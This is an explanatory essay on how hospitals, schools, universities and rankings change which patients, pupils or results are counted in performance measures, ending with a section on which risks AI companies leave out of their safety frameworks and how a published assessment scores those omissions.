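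Hospitals differed in how they coded palliative care from the start. *Do hospital standardized mortality ratios measure patient safety?* (2008), a study of Winnipeg hospitals conducted soon after the ratios were first released, used chart audits and statistical checks, and listed these differences among the obstacles to comparing hospitals.

### Mid Staffordshire and the West Midlands

Unlike the Canadian data, the English case includes independent evidence of how bad the care was. In the summer of 2007, a monitoring unit at Imperial College London, linked to the health-information company Dr Foster, reported high death rates at Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust in the West Midlands. The trust's board at first blamed coding errors, according to Digital Health's *Mid Staffs report demands stats overhaul* (2010). The Healthcare Commission, the regulator at the time, opened an investigation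 in 2008 and concluded that more patients had died over three years than expected, mainly because of "shocking" care for people who came in through the emergency department. On some wards, staff had left patients unwashed, unfed and without their medicines. A government inquiry later backed these findings.

Mid Staffordshire's ratings still improved. The journalist Hawkes (2010) pointed out in *Patient coding and the ratings game* that Dr Foster's 2009 guide ranked it the ninth safest hospital trust in England and one of the five most improved, in the same year that regulators listed it as in "urgent need" of improvement. For patients with a broken hip, the guide gave it a death rate of 19.87 against a national average of 100, which would have made it five times safer than the average hospital. Every other hospital in the guide's top 30 had a rate more than twice as high. Hawkes attributed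 ratings like these to differences in how hospitals assign diagnostic codes.

Palliative coding was one of those differences. Brian Jarman, a founder of the Imperial College unit, told a public inquiry in June 2011 that three trusts in the West Midlands had sharply increased their use of the palliative label between the first and third quarters of 2008. According to HSJ, a trade journal for health service managers, his figures for the end of that period were about 30% of patients at Mid Staffordshire, almost 40% at George Eliot and 78% at Walsall. These are probably shares of the patients who died. They can hardly be shares of everyone admitted, since even the heaviest user of the label in Telstra's 2022 data applied it to only 5.7% of stays. Jarman said such changes could happen only if the trusts "suddenly became terminal care hospitals overnight".

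Jarman believed the three trusts had taken part in a "concerted effort" to remove deaths from their records. He based this mostly on timing. The coding rules had become looser in 2007, allowing hospitals to use the label for patients with incurable conditions, which he thought could include diabetes and rheumatoid arthritis. But these trusts changed their coding a year later, just as the Healthcare Commission began investigating one of them. The regional health authority would not comment on whether it had encouraged the change, but told HSJ that all the trusts were checking their 2008 records for accuracy.

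The looser rules explain part of what happened across England. Chong and colleagues note that the share of deaths with a palliative code rose after the definition widened in 2007 and fell after it narrowed again in 2010. The rules explain less well why three neighbouring trusts changed their coding together a year late, but the trusts may have been slow to learn of the new definition, or one may have copied another. Jarman also had an interest in the outcome, because if coding had not distorted Mid Staffordshire's figures, the ratio his unit produced would have been at fault. The inquiry heard much argument about the trusts' intentions and made no formal finding.

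A hospital with documented failures of care got a flattering score, and unusual coding very probably contributed. There is no proof that anyone changed the codes to improve the score.

Other English evidence shows that the ratio can easily change without anyone trying to change it. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, studied a Shropshire trust whose ratio had risen from 99 to 118 in a year. They plotted observed and expected deaths separately and found that observed deaths had stayed steady. The trust looked worse because the model expected fewer deaths. Changes in records or patient mix can evidently make a hospital look worse as well as better. Robinson (2010), writing for a rival data firm in *Hospital standardised mortality ratios and their use as a measure of quality*, noted that hospital records had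 been improving for several reasons, including a system that paid hospitals according to the treatments they recorded. Managers who wanted fuller coding might have been thinking of income rather than the ratio.

Some of the variation comes from how hospitals organise care. Telstra found that the proportion of stays with a palliative label ranged from 0.9% to 5.7% across England, and that trusts with their own palliative team found it easier to apply the label. The firm considered dropping the label from the model but kept it, because without it the model predicted deaths less well for every group of diagnoses, and trusts with many dying patients would have looked worse than they were. Telstra also tested a narrower definition, counting the label only if it was in place on admission. In 2021/22 this would have cut the share of labelled stays from 2.8% to 1.5%, but the gap between the heaviest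 and lightest users stayed at 2.6 percentage points. England's replacement indicator counts all palliative deaths.

### Refusing patients and exempting them

A palliative label changes the record of a patient the hospital has already treated, but surgeons can protect their figures earlier by declining to operate. In 1989, New York became the first place to require public reporting of heart surgery results, after state data had shown large differences between hospitals. Britain later published death rates for individual surgeons. In *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026) reviewed what followed and found modest improvements in some outcomes, but also reports of surgeons avoiding high-risk cases.

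Turning a patient away is much worse for them than relabelling, because they may lose the only treatment that could help, while a patient with the wrong code still gets the operation. It is also harder to detect, since a register of operations doesn't include those that never took place. The surgeon's motive is usually unclear, because declining to operate on someone who would probably die on the table can be good judgement. Leivaditis and colleagues wrote a narrative review and did not formally grade the studies they drew on, so their work is better evidence that avoidance happens than of how common it is.

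New York and Massachusetts have had rules that leave some of the sickest heart patients out of the published figures. These rules let a surgeon take on a desperate case without risking a bad score, but they also give a hospital a reason to describe a borderline patient as sick enough to qualify, especially once the patient has died. If the number of exempt patients rises after the rule comes in, surgeons may be accepting people they used to refuse, which was the aim, or staff may be describing the same patients differently. The published death rate would fall in the second case and might not change in the first, but the number of exempt patients would rise in both. Telling which happened requires the clinical notes or a record of the patients surgeons turned away.

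British family doctors have a more formal power to exempt patients. Since 2004 the Quality and Outcomes Framework has paid practices for meeting targets, such as getting patients' blood pressure or blood sugar below a certain level. Exception reporting lets a practice leave a patient out of the calculation if, for example, the patient does not follow the treatment, cannot safely take the drug or has only just joined. If 70 of a practice's 100 patients with diabetes meet the target, the practice scores 70%. Exempting ten of the 30 who miss it raises the score to 70 out of 90, or 78%.

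There are good reasons for exception reporting, which spares doctors from pressing unwanted treatment on patients or losing money over things they can't control. Holdroyd, McCann and colleagues (2025) summarised 14 earlier reviews in *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*. They report that several of these reviews noted gaming of the scheme, and that exception reporting leaves room for it. Patients who were older or poorer, or who had several illnesses, were slightly more likely to be exempt, and exempt patients were more likely to die in the following year.

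These findings fit both explanations. Strict targets make least sense for frail patients, so a conscientious doctor would exempt more of them, and more of them would die whatever the doctor did. A doctor who wanted the money would also exempt frail patients, since they are the hardest to get to the target. If exemptions were concentrated in practices just short of the score they needed for full payment, that would be stronger evidence that money was the motive, because patients' health gives no reason for such a pattern. Even when an exemption is justified, the practice no longer earns anything extra for treating that patient well, and exempted patients are on average those with the most to lose.

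### Choosing which measures count

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older people, adjusts doctors' pay using scores that depend partly on measures they choose. The scheme covers about 880,000 clinicians. Since 2017 a practice has been able to pick any six of nearly 300 quality measures, and those six make up almost half of its overall score. Because Medicare compares each practice with others on the same measure, a practice can raise its score by picking measures on which it already does better than others. The rules explicitly allow this, and the flexibility was meant to bring in many different kinds of practice.

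Roberts, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patient Experiences and Assessment of Gaming Among Large Clinician Practices*, tested whether practices chose this way under an earlier scheme. From 2014, practices with 100 or more clinicians had to publish the results of a patient survey covering 11 subjects, such as communication. They could decide whether the results also counted towards their pay, but had to include all 11 subjects or none. Because publication was mandatory, the researchers knew the scores even of practices that left them out of their pay calculation, which is rarely possible in studies of voluntary reporting.

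The researchers sorted 301 practices into fifths by their first survey results. That year, 78.9% of the top fifth and 65.9% of the bottom fifth included the survey in their pay score, a gap that could have been due to chance. Two years later the figures were 96.3% and 67.9%, a gap much less likely to be due to chance. The timing is the most persuasive part of the study, because practices learned each year's results only after choosing whether to include them. They therefore made their first choice largely without knowing how they had done, and the gap widened once they knew. Among practices that started in 2014, those with the best scores became more likely to include the survey and those with the worst became less likely.

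The sample is small, because only the 140 practices that started in 2014 could have a result two years on, which leaves roughly 28 in each fifth. About two-thirds of the worst performers kept including results that probably hurt them, so many practices either didn't calculate their advantage or didn't care about it. Roberts and colleagues observed choices and had no direct evidence of motives. Still, this is better evidence of strategic choice than the Canadian or English coding data, because the practices' behaviour changed when they received the information they would need to choose strategically.

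The researchers also checked whether compulsory publication had improved care. Practices with 111 to 150 clinicians had to publish their surveys, while those with 50 to 89 did not. The researchers used a separate survey of 21,738 patients to compare how patients' experiences changed in the two groups. They found no improvement that they could link to the requirement, although making everyone report the same measure did give patients a fairer comparison.

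In a voluntary reporting programme for stroke care, by contrast, hospitals that had already won quality awards were more likely to opt in. The American Heart Association runs a registry in which hospitals record how they treat stroke patients. In 2019 it invited them to publish their results on seven measures, such as giving clot-dissolving drugs in time. Mullen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting of Quality and Clinical Outcomes*, found that 1,582 of 2,423 hospitals (65.3%) were taking part in 2021. Of the participants, 76.4% had won one of the registry's quality awards for 2018, compared with 37.7% of the hospitals that stayed out. Hospitals with a gold or silver award had more than three times the odds of publishing, after adjustment for size, region and other characteristics.

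Under the theory of unravelling, the third of registry hospitals that did not publish their results should have done so, since they already had the data and publishing it cost little. But most patients have probably never heard of the registry, let alone checked which of its members are missing from the website. Hospitals did respond to a reward for taking part. Participation more than doubled after the magazine *US News & World Report* announced that its rankings would give hospitals credit for transparency if they published, whatever their results.

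The hospitals that did not publish their results gave only slightly worse care than those that did. Their patients received all the recommended care for which they were eligible in 92.3% of cases, compared with 95.2% at the hospitals that published. The figure for both groups combined was about 94.6%, so the published results overstated the quality of care in the registry by about 0.6 percentage points. Patients' outcomes were also similar, although the odds of dying in hospital or being discharged to a hospice were slightly higher at the hospitals that published, after adjustment for how ill their patients were.

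Better-performing hospitals volunteered more often, but that is far from proof that the others were hiding anything. Mullen and colleagues, some of whom work for the Heart Association or *US News*, did not ask hospitals why they stayed out. The hospitals that did so were smaller and less often teaching hospitals, and may have had nobody to handle the programme.

### When coverage shrinks because care has changed

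In all these cases, someone at the hospital or practice chose a label, a patient or a measure. Coverage can also shrink because medicine changes while the definition of what counts stays the same. *Multiyear Rehospitalization Rates and Hospital Outcomes in an Integrated Health Care System* (Escobar, Plimier and colleagues, 2019) covers 1.38 million hospital stays at Kaiser Permanente's 21 hospitals in Northern California. The researchers worked at Kaiser, which both insures and treats patients. Its public quality rating depended partly on how many patients returned to hospital within 30 days of going home.

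The public definition left out stays of less than 24 hours, patients with gaps in their insurance, and patients the hospital kept only for observation. Observation is meant for patients who may not need a full admission, and federal rules base the distinction on whether the doctor expects the stay to span two midnights. Over the study period, observation-only stays rose from 9.4% to 20.4% of the total, and the definition covered less and less of what happened in the hospitals.

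| Share that the public-reporting definition captured | June 2010 to May 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| All hospital stays | 68.6% | 57.2% |
| Unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days | 58.0% | 45.2% |
| Unplanned return or death within 30 days of discharge | 48.5% | 37.6% |

The last row is a composite outcome, which counts a patient who suffers either event. By 2017 the public measure missed more than six in ten of these patients.

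Total admissions, including observation stays, fell by 13% relative to membership, which relabelling alone would not produce. Kaiser also had a reason to prefer shorter, less intensive stays regardless of its rating, because it receives a fixed sum for each member and earns nothing extra by admitting people. Reclassification could still have played a part, since Medicare began fining hospitals for excess returns in October 2012, Kaiser's own rating was at stake, and moving patients to observation took them out of the measure. Escobar and colleagues did not test for intent.

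The choice of denominator could still have misled a reader about the trend. Between the first year and the period 2015 to 2017, the proportion of patients who returned unplanned as full inpatients fell from 11.1% to 10.3%. The overall rate of unplanned returns rose from 12.0% to 12.6%, because returns for observation more than doubled. Patients had also become sicker, and after the researchers adjusted for this, the overall rate was about 10% lower by the end of the study than in its first year.

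## What happened when schools and universities could influence who counted?

Schools, like hospitals, write many of the records that decide whose results count. In the 1996–97 school year, Florida introduced a reading and mathematics test and used it to identify low-performing schools. The test was compulsory for pupils in ordinary classes, pupils with speech or language impairments, and those taught in hospital or at home. For pupils with any other disability, from autism to learning disabilities, staff and parents decided whether the pupil would take the test, and the state left any score out of the school's results. A school could therefore raise its average by recording that a weak pupil had one of these other disabilities.

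### Disability labels in Florida

School staff have more latitude in deciding whether a slow reader has a learning disability than in deciding whether a child is blind. Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, tested whether schools used that latitude. They followed pupils from kindergarten to eighth grade in six large Florida counties between 1991–92 and 1998–99. They compared each pupil's disability status before and after the test began, so fixed differences between pupils could not explain the result.

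The share of pupils with a label that excluded them from the results rose from 7.3% in the first year to 8.8% in the year before the test and 10.8% in the last year. Because the share was already rising before the test, the increase proves little by itself. The timing of new labels is stronger evidence. Fourth grade was the first year in which a pupil's score counted. Among children poor enough to qualify for free school lunches, the proportion who acquired an exempt label between third and fourth grade rose from 3.3% to 3.8% after testing began. It hardly changed between the other elementary grades, and among better-off children it did not rise even between third and fourth grade. A general trend towards diagnosing more disabilities would not explain why the increase was concentrated among poor children about to take their first counted test.

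The study's estimates consistently suggest that testing raised a pupil's chance of having an exempt label, but the size of the increase depends heavily on the model. The best-known estimate is 5.6 percentage points, more than half the average rate. It does not account for the existing trend, and it is doubtful because the overall share rose by only about two points between the years before the test and the years after. When Figlio and Getzler allowed for a general trend, they estimated increases of 1.0 point for better-off pupils and 4.9 points for poorer ones. In the two counties where they also had earlier test scores, and with a separate trend for each group, they estimated increases of 1.2 and 2.8 points.

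Schools were also more likely to label pupils as disabled if they had done badly in mathematics the year before, especially in high-poverty schools, which had more reason to worry about how the state would rate them. The test may simply have drawn attention to children who needed help. To check this, the researchers looked only at pupils who had either a learning disability, which was exempt, or a non-exempt disability. After testing began, low scorers became more likely to move into the exempt category. Since these children already had a recognised disability, better detection of need explains the shift less well.

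Some of the new labels may still have helped children. Figlio and Getzler acknowledge the view that too few children received special education before the test. But special education cost about 1.9 times as much per pupil as ordinary schooling, and many states limited the number of pupils per special education teacher, so a child with a doubtful diagnosis could displace one with a greater need. Florida's rule allowed schools to exempt pupils with real disabilities but not to invent disabilities, and the data cannot show which diagnoses were wrong.

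### Test exemptions in Texas

Texas had been rating schools since 1993 by the share of pupils who passed a state test. To reach a given category, a school needed a high enough pass rate among all its pupils and also among its white, Black, Hispanic and low-income pupils separately, though a group counted only if it was large enough. A low pass rate in one group could therefore lower the whole school's rating.

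Suppose the threshold is 80% and 31 of a school's 40 low-income pupils, or 77.5%, would pass. If the school exempts two who would fail, the rate becomes 31 out of 38, or 81.6%, and the school may move up a category. A school where only 24 of the 40 would pass would reach 63% by doing the same, and its rating would not change.

In *Tinkering Toward Accolades* (2006), the economists Julie Cullen and Randall Reback used this difference to test whether schools were exempting pupils strategically. They compared changes in exemption rates between groups of pupils in the same school, between schools, and between periods with different rules. If schools were acting strategically, exemptions should have risen most where they could change a rating. Groups whose exemptions would make no difference served as the comparison. Cullen and Reback found a moderate degree of strategic behaviour.

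Money is the main rival explanation for the growth in disability labels in Texas. Earlier work by Cullen, which Figlio and Getzler cite, found that financial incentives could explain nearly 40% of it. But extra funding would give a school a reason to label pupils in any group, whether or not that group was close to a threshold, so it can't easily explain a pattern that follows the rating rule.

The exemptions also made progress look better than it was. *Accountability Texas-style* (2012) reports that elementary schools disproportionately kept low-achieving pupils out of the high-stakes test through special education exemptions, language exemptions and missing scores. Results on that test improved, but a second test with no consequences for schools did not show the same gains. Teaching to the test could also explain some of this gap. In high schools, the study found sharp increases in the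 number of pupils who repeated ninth grade or disappeared from the records. Either would keep a weak pupil out of the tenth-grade exam, but would harm the pupil much more than an exemption.

Texas later brought pupils in special education into the ratings. Choi linked the school and employment records of all pupils in Texas public schools between 1994 and 2019, and found that schools responded by excusing more special education pupils from the test, particularly those with low past scores, which still kept them out of the ratings. Choi also found that the exclusions led to fewer pupils finishing high school and fewer having jobs as adults. These outcomes make it harder to believe that the schools were mainly sparing vulnerable children a pointless exam.

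The same rating system also improved some pupils' education. *When Does Accountability Work?*, an Education Next article on the Texas ratings, reports that pressure to avoid a low rating led low-scoring pupils to do significantly better on the tenth-grade mathematics exam. Texas schools at risk of a low rating evidently both taught their weakest pupils better and stopped counting some of them.

### Groups too small to count

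The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, required US schools to count pupils with disabilities. It also set a target for each racial or ethnic group, for low-income pupils, for pupils with disabilities and for those with limited English. If one group missed the target, so did the whole school. But each state chose the minimum size at which a group counted, subject to federal approval, and smaller groups automatically passed.

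A hypothetical school has 300 tested pupils, in a state where at least 45% of each group must reach the required standard. Of its 28 pupils with disabilities, 7 (25%) reach it, as do 190 of the other 272 pupils, so the school's overall rate is 66%. If the state's minimum group size is 20, the pupils with disabilities count as a group and the school fails. With a minimum of 30, the school passes because these pupils are not rated as a separate group, even though the pupils have learned the same amount.

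Simpson, Gong and Marion (2006), in *Effect of Minimum Cell Sizes and Confidence Interval Sizes for Special Education*, used real test results from five states to calculate how many schools would pass under different minimum group sizes. The table shows their results for a western state with 723 schools. They considered only the overall pass rate and the rate for pupils with disabilities, so these are not the state's official results.

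| Minimum group size | Schools that pass | Pupils with disabilities left out of the group rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.6% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 26.5% | 6.9% |
| 30 | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| 60 | 70.1% | 67.5% |
| 100 | 75.8% | 87.5% |

About a third of the state's pupils with disabilities were proficient in English, compared with 77% of all pupils and a target of 65%, so a school that had to count them as a group would usually fail. When the minimum group size was 60, more than 99% of the schools that passed had too few such pupils for the group to count. These pupils still counted towards the overall rate, but most schools could reach the target without them. Simpson and colleagues said that the loss of so many pupils threatened the validity of the system.

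States had a statistical reason for setting a minimum group size. In a group of ten, one child's result changes the pass rate by ten percentage points. Education Next adds that small groups can raise privacy concerns, since readers may be able to work out how an individual child did. These arguments justify some minimum, but they don't explain why states chose such different ones. Louisiana counted a group once it had 10 pupils. California required 50 pupils who also made up 15% of those tested, or 100 pupils regardless of their share. In a California school with 1,000 tested pupils, a group of 99 did not count.

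Olson and Jacobson (2006), in *Analysis Finds Minority NCLB Scores Widely Excluded*, reported an Associated Press estimate that the scores of about 1.9 million pupils nationwide were not counted in their racial or ethnic group. The omissions affected fewer than 2% of white pupils, roughly 10% of Black and Hispanic pupils, more than a third of Asian pupils and nearly half of American Indian pupils. Dianne Piché, who ran a civil rights group, said, "I do think that states have gamed the system." A Californian official replied that a pupil missing from an ethnic group might still count among English learners, or in the district's results. The federal education department pointed out that, on the same figures, about 93% of pupils did count in a racial or ethnic group.

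The unevenness could arise without intent, because any minimum group size will mostly remove small minorities. But state leaders were openly worried about how many schools would fail, and Simpson and colleagues write that states were looking for ways to reduce the effect of pupils with disabilities on the results. A school whose group fell below the minimum had usually done nothing to cause this. The state had set the scope, the federal government had approved it, and the school passed under the rule as written.

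A school could still influence whether its group was large enough to count. One with 31 pupils with disabilities, in a state with a minimum of 30, needed to remove only two labels to fall below the minimum. Writing before the Act had taken full effect, Figlio and Getzler predicted a different tactic, in which schools would add "ringers" to the group, such as able pupils with mild dyslexia. If 12 of 30 pupils in a group are proficient, the rate is 40%. Adding three more who are sure to pass makes it 15 out of 33, or 45.5%, just enough to meet a 45% target. Schools had gained under Florida's old rule by giving the disability label to their weakest pupils, but under the new one they could gain by giving it to stronger pupils.

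### English pupils who left before the January count

In England, a secondary school's published results cover the pupils on its roll in January of Year 11, the year they turn 16 and take their GCSE exams. A pupil who leaves in December is not counted, even after more than four years at the school. Losing a pupil who would have failed therefore raises the school's pass rate, just as exempting a patient could raise a British family doctor's score.

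Ofsted, the English schools inspectorate, defines off-rolling as removing a pupil without a formal exclusion, or encouraging the parents to do so, mainly in the school's interest. That definition, quoted in BERA's *Exploring senior leaders’ experiences of off-rolling in mainstream secondary schools in England*, depends on motive, but the national pupil census doesn't record why a pupil left. The practice clearly breaks the rules. Ofsted (2019) described one clear case as "never acceptable" and warned that schools caught off-rolling were likely to receive its lowest grade for leadership.

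Formal exclusion, or expulsion, is easier to study because schools must report it. English schools may expel pupils only for bad behaviour, so expelling someone for poor results is unlawful. In *Autonomous Schools and Strategic Pupil Exclusion*, Machin and Sandi (2018) examined 79,868 permanent exclusions between 2001 and 2015. Almost 80% of Year 11 exclusions fell before the January count, compared with well under half in the same months for each of the four younger year groups.

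Machin and Sandi studied academies, state schools with more freedom over how they are run, which critics had accused of expelling weak pupils to improve their results. They concluded that discipline was a better explanation for the expulsions than manipulation, at least at these schools. Academies did expel more pupils after conversion, especially the early ones that replaced struggling schools before 2010. But the pupils they expelled had been no weaker academically than those expelled by other schools, and the early academies more often let expelled pupils sit their exams at the school. The academies whose expulsions rose most were not the ones whose results improved most. The researchers also simulated what would have happened if the expelled pupils had stayed. The academies' gains would have become statistically insignificant only if each of these pupils had lowered the results of everyone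 else in the year by more than 30% of a standard deviation, which the researchers thought implausible.

This is good evidence that expulsions did not produce the academies' gains. It is weaker evidence about the January date, because academies and other schools could both have timed their exclusions to avoid it. Head teachers may also be reluctant to expel a pupil in the last months before the exams. In any case, Year 11 accounted for only 12% of the exclusions, or about 700 pupils a year across England.

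Informal departures are far more common and much harder to interpret. In *Who's left?*, Nye describes how the research group FFT Education Datalab traced pupils who left state schools before the end of Year 11. In one year group, about 22,300 had left the state system. After excluding those who had probably emigrated or moved to private schools, the group estimated that 6,200 to 7,700 pupils, a little over 1% of the year group, were still in England but had taken no exams or had not counted in any school's results. Nye suspected that some of them had been off-rolled, but did not think data alone could show how many.

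Crenna-Jennings and Hutchinson (2019), of the Education Policy Institute, used a broader measure in a report sponsored by a teaching union. They counted every departure except formal exclusions and those with a visible family reason, such as a change of address. On this measure, 10.1% of the pupils who reached Year 11 in 2017 had at least one unexplained exit during secondary school, up from 9.0% three years earlier. The institute's first estimate for the 2017 group, published six months before this report, was 8.1%. Among other changes, the researchers had since stopped treating a move to a school with a better inspection grade as explained. The revisions raised the 2017 estimate by 2 percentage points, more than the 1.1-point increase over the three years.

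Pupils with a recognised vulnerability, such as a special educational need or a history of social care, made up about three-quarters of those with unexplained exits, compared with 57% of all pupils. Schools might want to lose such pupils, but their families may also have better reasons to look for another school. Crenna-Jennings and Hutchinson judged from the pattern of exits around Year 11 that some were probably deliberate gaming and others were in the child's interest. People they consulted said that a trust that runs several schools could also gather its weaker pupils in one of them, so that only that school looked bad and the results of the rest improved.

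Inspectors could learn more about motives than the statisticians could, because they could visit the schools and ask. Ofsted's *Off-rolling* (2019) identified about 340 schools from which exceptional numbers of pupils had left between Years 10 and 11 for two years running, after allowing for the kinds of pupils they taught. These were 11% of secondary schools but accounted for 22% of the pupils who left between those years. Between September 2018 and June 2019, inspectors visited around 100 schools with high pupil movement. Five published inspection reports from that period mention off-rolling. Many schools had ordinary explanations, such as families leaving the area or a specialist engineering school for teenagers opening nearby.

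Off-rolling may be that rare, or it may be hard to prove once a parent has agreed to the move. Teachers' accounts suggest that it is hard to prove. According to The Week's *Off-rolling*, one in four teachers in England told Ofsted that pupils had left their schools illegitimately, and some said that schools approached parents whom they saw as "an easy touch". But several teachers can report the same case, so the figure doesn't show that a quarter of schools off-roll pupils.

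The pandemic accidentally tested how much the published results mattered. The government cancelled exams in 2021 and published no school results for that year group. FFT Education Datalab's *How many pupils leave schools between Year 7 and Year 11* (2024) found that 6.6% of these pupils had left mainstream state schools by the spring of Year 11, compared with around 7% of the year groups of 2019 and 2023. They left at much the same rate as the 2023 group until the spring of Year 10, and then departures slowed. That would fit with schools having less reason to push pupils out, but the slowdown began with the first national lockdown, when families were also less likely to move. Even if the missing results explain the whole difference, it is only roughly 2,000 pupils, and most departures would have happened anyway.

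For most schools, the choice of whom to count makes little difference. FFT Education Datalab's *Three options for reflecting pupil movements in Key Stage 4 performance measures* (2025) recalculated Progress 8, the main measure of how much pupils improve during secondary school, for 3,134 schools. It counted the pupils who had started at each school in Year 7 instead of those who finished Year 11 there four years later. More than 2,100 schools moved by no more than a tenth of a grade per subject. Ten schools dropped by at least half a grade per subject, and 22 rose by at least that much. The calculation was harsh on schools that had lost pupils, because it treated pupils it couldn't trace, including those who had emigrated, as having earned no qualifications.

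The few large changes still matter to parents considering those schools. An earlier analysis by the same group, reported in Tes' *Ministers urged to tackle league table gaming*, found that some schools' GCSE pass rates would fall by up to 17 percentage points if early leavers were counted. In the more recent data, FFT Education Datalab found 24 schools whose Year 11 was more than 25% smaller than their Year 7 had been. Some of these were near specialist schools that admit pupils at 14, so even a loss that large is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove off-rolling.

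### Law schools and their part-time students

Universities are usually judged by private rankings rather than state ratings, and the publisher decides whose results count. For many years, the *US News & World Report* law school ranking used the admission test scores and undergraduate grades of full-time students only. *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009), by the sociologists Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland, draws on interviews with people who worked in law schools to describe how the ranking changed the schools' behaviour. One tactic was to offer weaker applicants a place on the part-time programme, where their scores would not count.

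Suppose a law school admits seven students with test scores of 155, 156, 158, 160, 162, 163 and 165. The median is 160. If the school moves the two students with the lowest scores to its part-time programme, the median of the full-time class becomes 162. All seven still attend the school, and the part-time students may transfer to the full-time class after their first year.

A part-time programme can legitimately serve people with jobs or children, and its lighter load may suit a student who is likely to struggle. The tactic is easier to recognise when a school steers applicants who wanted full-time places into the part-time programme. Interviews are well suited to uncovering this motive, which enrolment figures would not reveal, but they can't establish how many schools used the tactic or how far they rose in the ranking as a result. The schools reported accurate figures for the students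 *US News* asked about, so they followed the rule as written. The magazine began to count part-time students in the ranking it published in 2009.

### The doctoral students missing from a ranking

The University of Southern California's Rossier School of Education also left weaker applicants out of its figures, but in its case the rule required it to count them. *US News* asked education schools how selective their doctoral programmes were, including the PhD, which mainly trains researchers, and the EdD, a professional doctorate for people such as school leaders. The law firm Jones Day, which the university hired to investigate, reported in 2022 that Rossier had for years given figures only for its PhD students. The EdD was much larger and admitted a higher proportion of its applicants.

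If a hypothetical school admits 30 of 300 PhD applicants and 500 of 1,000 EdD applicants, it accepts 41% of its doctoral applicants overall. If it counts only the PhD, it can report a rate of 10%.

Every number in such a return may be accurate for the PhD, but the return falsely implies that they cover all doctoral students, so it is both an exclusion and a misreport. It is also easier to prove than off-rolling or a doubtful diagnosis, because an investigator can compare the magazine's question with the school's admissions records without establishing anyone's motive. The university withdrew Rossier from the ranking in 2022. The omission had made the school look more selective than it was, but selectivity was only one part of the ranking, so the omission may not fully explain Rossier's position.

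### British researchers whom universities did not submit

Public funding bodies have assessed research at British universities every few years since 1986, and for most of that time each university openly chose which of its researchers to submit. In the 2014 round, panels of academics graded publications from one star to four. Newspapers and universities then ranked departments by their average grades.

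A department with six researchers whose work averages 3.5 stars and four whose work averages 2 could raise its overall average from 2.9 to 3.5 by submitting only the six. Funding depended partly on how many researchers a university submitted, which should have discouraged this. But in England only work with three or four stars earned money, so a department lost no funding by leaving out a researcher whose publications would all have received two.

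The economist Nicholas Stern reviewed the system for the government in 2016. He saw selection as an opportunity for gaming and was concerned that it could harm the morale and careers of researchers whom universities left out. He recommended that universities submit all their research-active staff, and the next assessment largely adopted this.

Selection was also a reasonable way to find and fund the best research, because panels saved time by reading only what universities considered their best. But the resulting average misleads readers who take it as a measure of the whole department. Of two departments with an average of 3.5, one could have submitted all its researchers and the other fewer than half. Neither would have broken any rule, since the funding bodies designed the assessment to let universities choose whom to submit.

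### Rankings that count only the best results

The *Times Higher Education* Impact Rankings let universities choose some of the goals that count towards their score. The rankings began in 2019 and rate universities against the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which include reducing poverty, protecting the oceans and acting on climate change. In the early editions, a university had to enter the seventeenth goal, on partnerships, and at least three others of its choice. The partnership goal made up 22% of the overall score, and its three best results among the other goals made up 26% each.

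A university might score 70 on partnerships and 85, 80, 75, 50 and 30 on five other goals. Its overall score would be 0.22 × 70 + 0.26 × (85 + 80 + 75), or 77.8. If the five other goals shared the remaining 78% of the weight equally, it would score 65.3. The university can disclose the 50 and the 30 and still get the higher figure, because the formula counts only the three highest of those five scores.

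This gives universities one less reason to leave out goals on which they expect to do badly, because a low score there won't reduce their overall score. The publisher also ranks universities on each goal separately, however, so a poor result may still embarrass them. The rule also suits specialist institutions such as a landlocked music college, which has little to report on marine life and for which a low score on that goal would not be a useful measure. But the overall ranking compares universities on different subjects. One may score 78 through its work on health, education and gender equality, and another may get the same score through energy, water and climate, while both do badly on goals that the overall score leaves out. The publisher invites universities to enter only their strongest goals.

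## Which risks do AI companies leave out of their safety frameworks, and why?

AI companies write their own lists of risks, whereas universities that enter the Impact Rankings choose from a fixed list of 17 goals. Of the twelve frontier safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, nine cover two to four types of severe risk. These are usually some combination of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Most of the companies don't explain why they chose these risks and left out others. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for justifying their exclusions.

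### What a short list does to the score

Stelling and colleagues judge a company's list of risks on coverage and justification. To score well on coverage, the company should include the main risks in the research literature, which for chatbot models are cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control. It should also break loss of control down into parts, such as deception and self-replication. To score well on justification, it should either include all of these risks or give strong reasons for each omission, based on published research, its own threat modelling or named outside experts. It gets extra credit for saying what would make it add a risk later.

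| Company | Coverage | Justification | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 33% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 24% |
| Meta | 25% | 10% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 10% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 18% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 18% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 10% | 16% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% | 11% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 8% |

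Amazon is typical of the companies that scored zero for justification. It covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research but gives no reason for omitting manipulation and loss of control. Google DeepMind's 10% is harder to understand, because the researchers credit it with covering all the suggested domains and breaking down loss of control. Under the wording of the criterion, that should leave it little to justify.

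Each criterion is worth 5% of the total score, because it makes up half of a sub-score that counts for 40% of one of the four dimensions. A company can therefore lose at most 10 points for a short, unexplained list. OpenAI earned about 6 points from the two criteria and Cohere 1, a difference that accounts for roughly a fifth of the gap between their overall scores. A company with a short list can avoid the loss if it justifies the list well enough, because a strong justification satisfies the coverage criterion too, although no company's justification met that standard.

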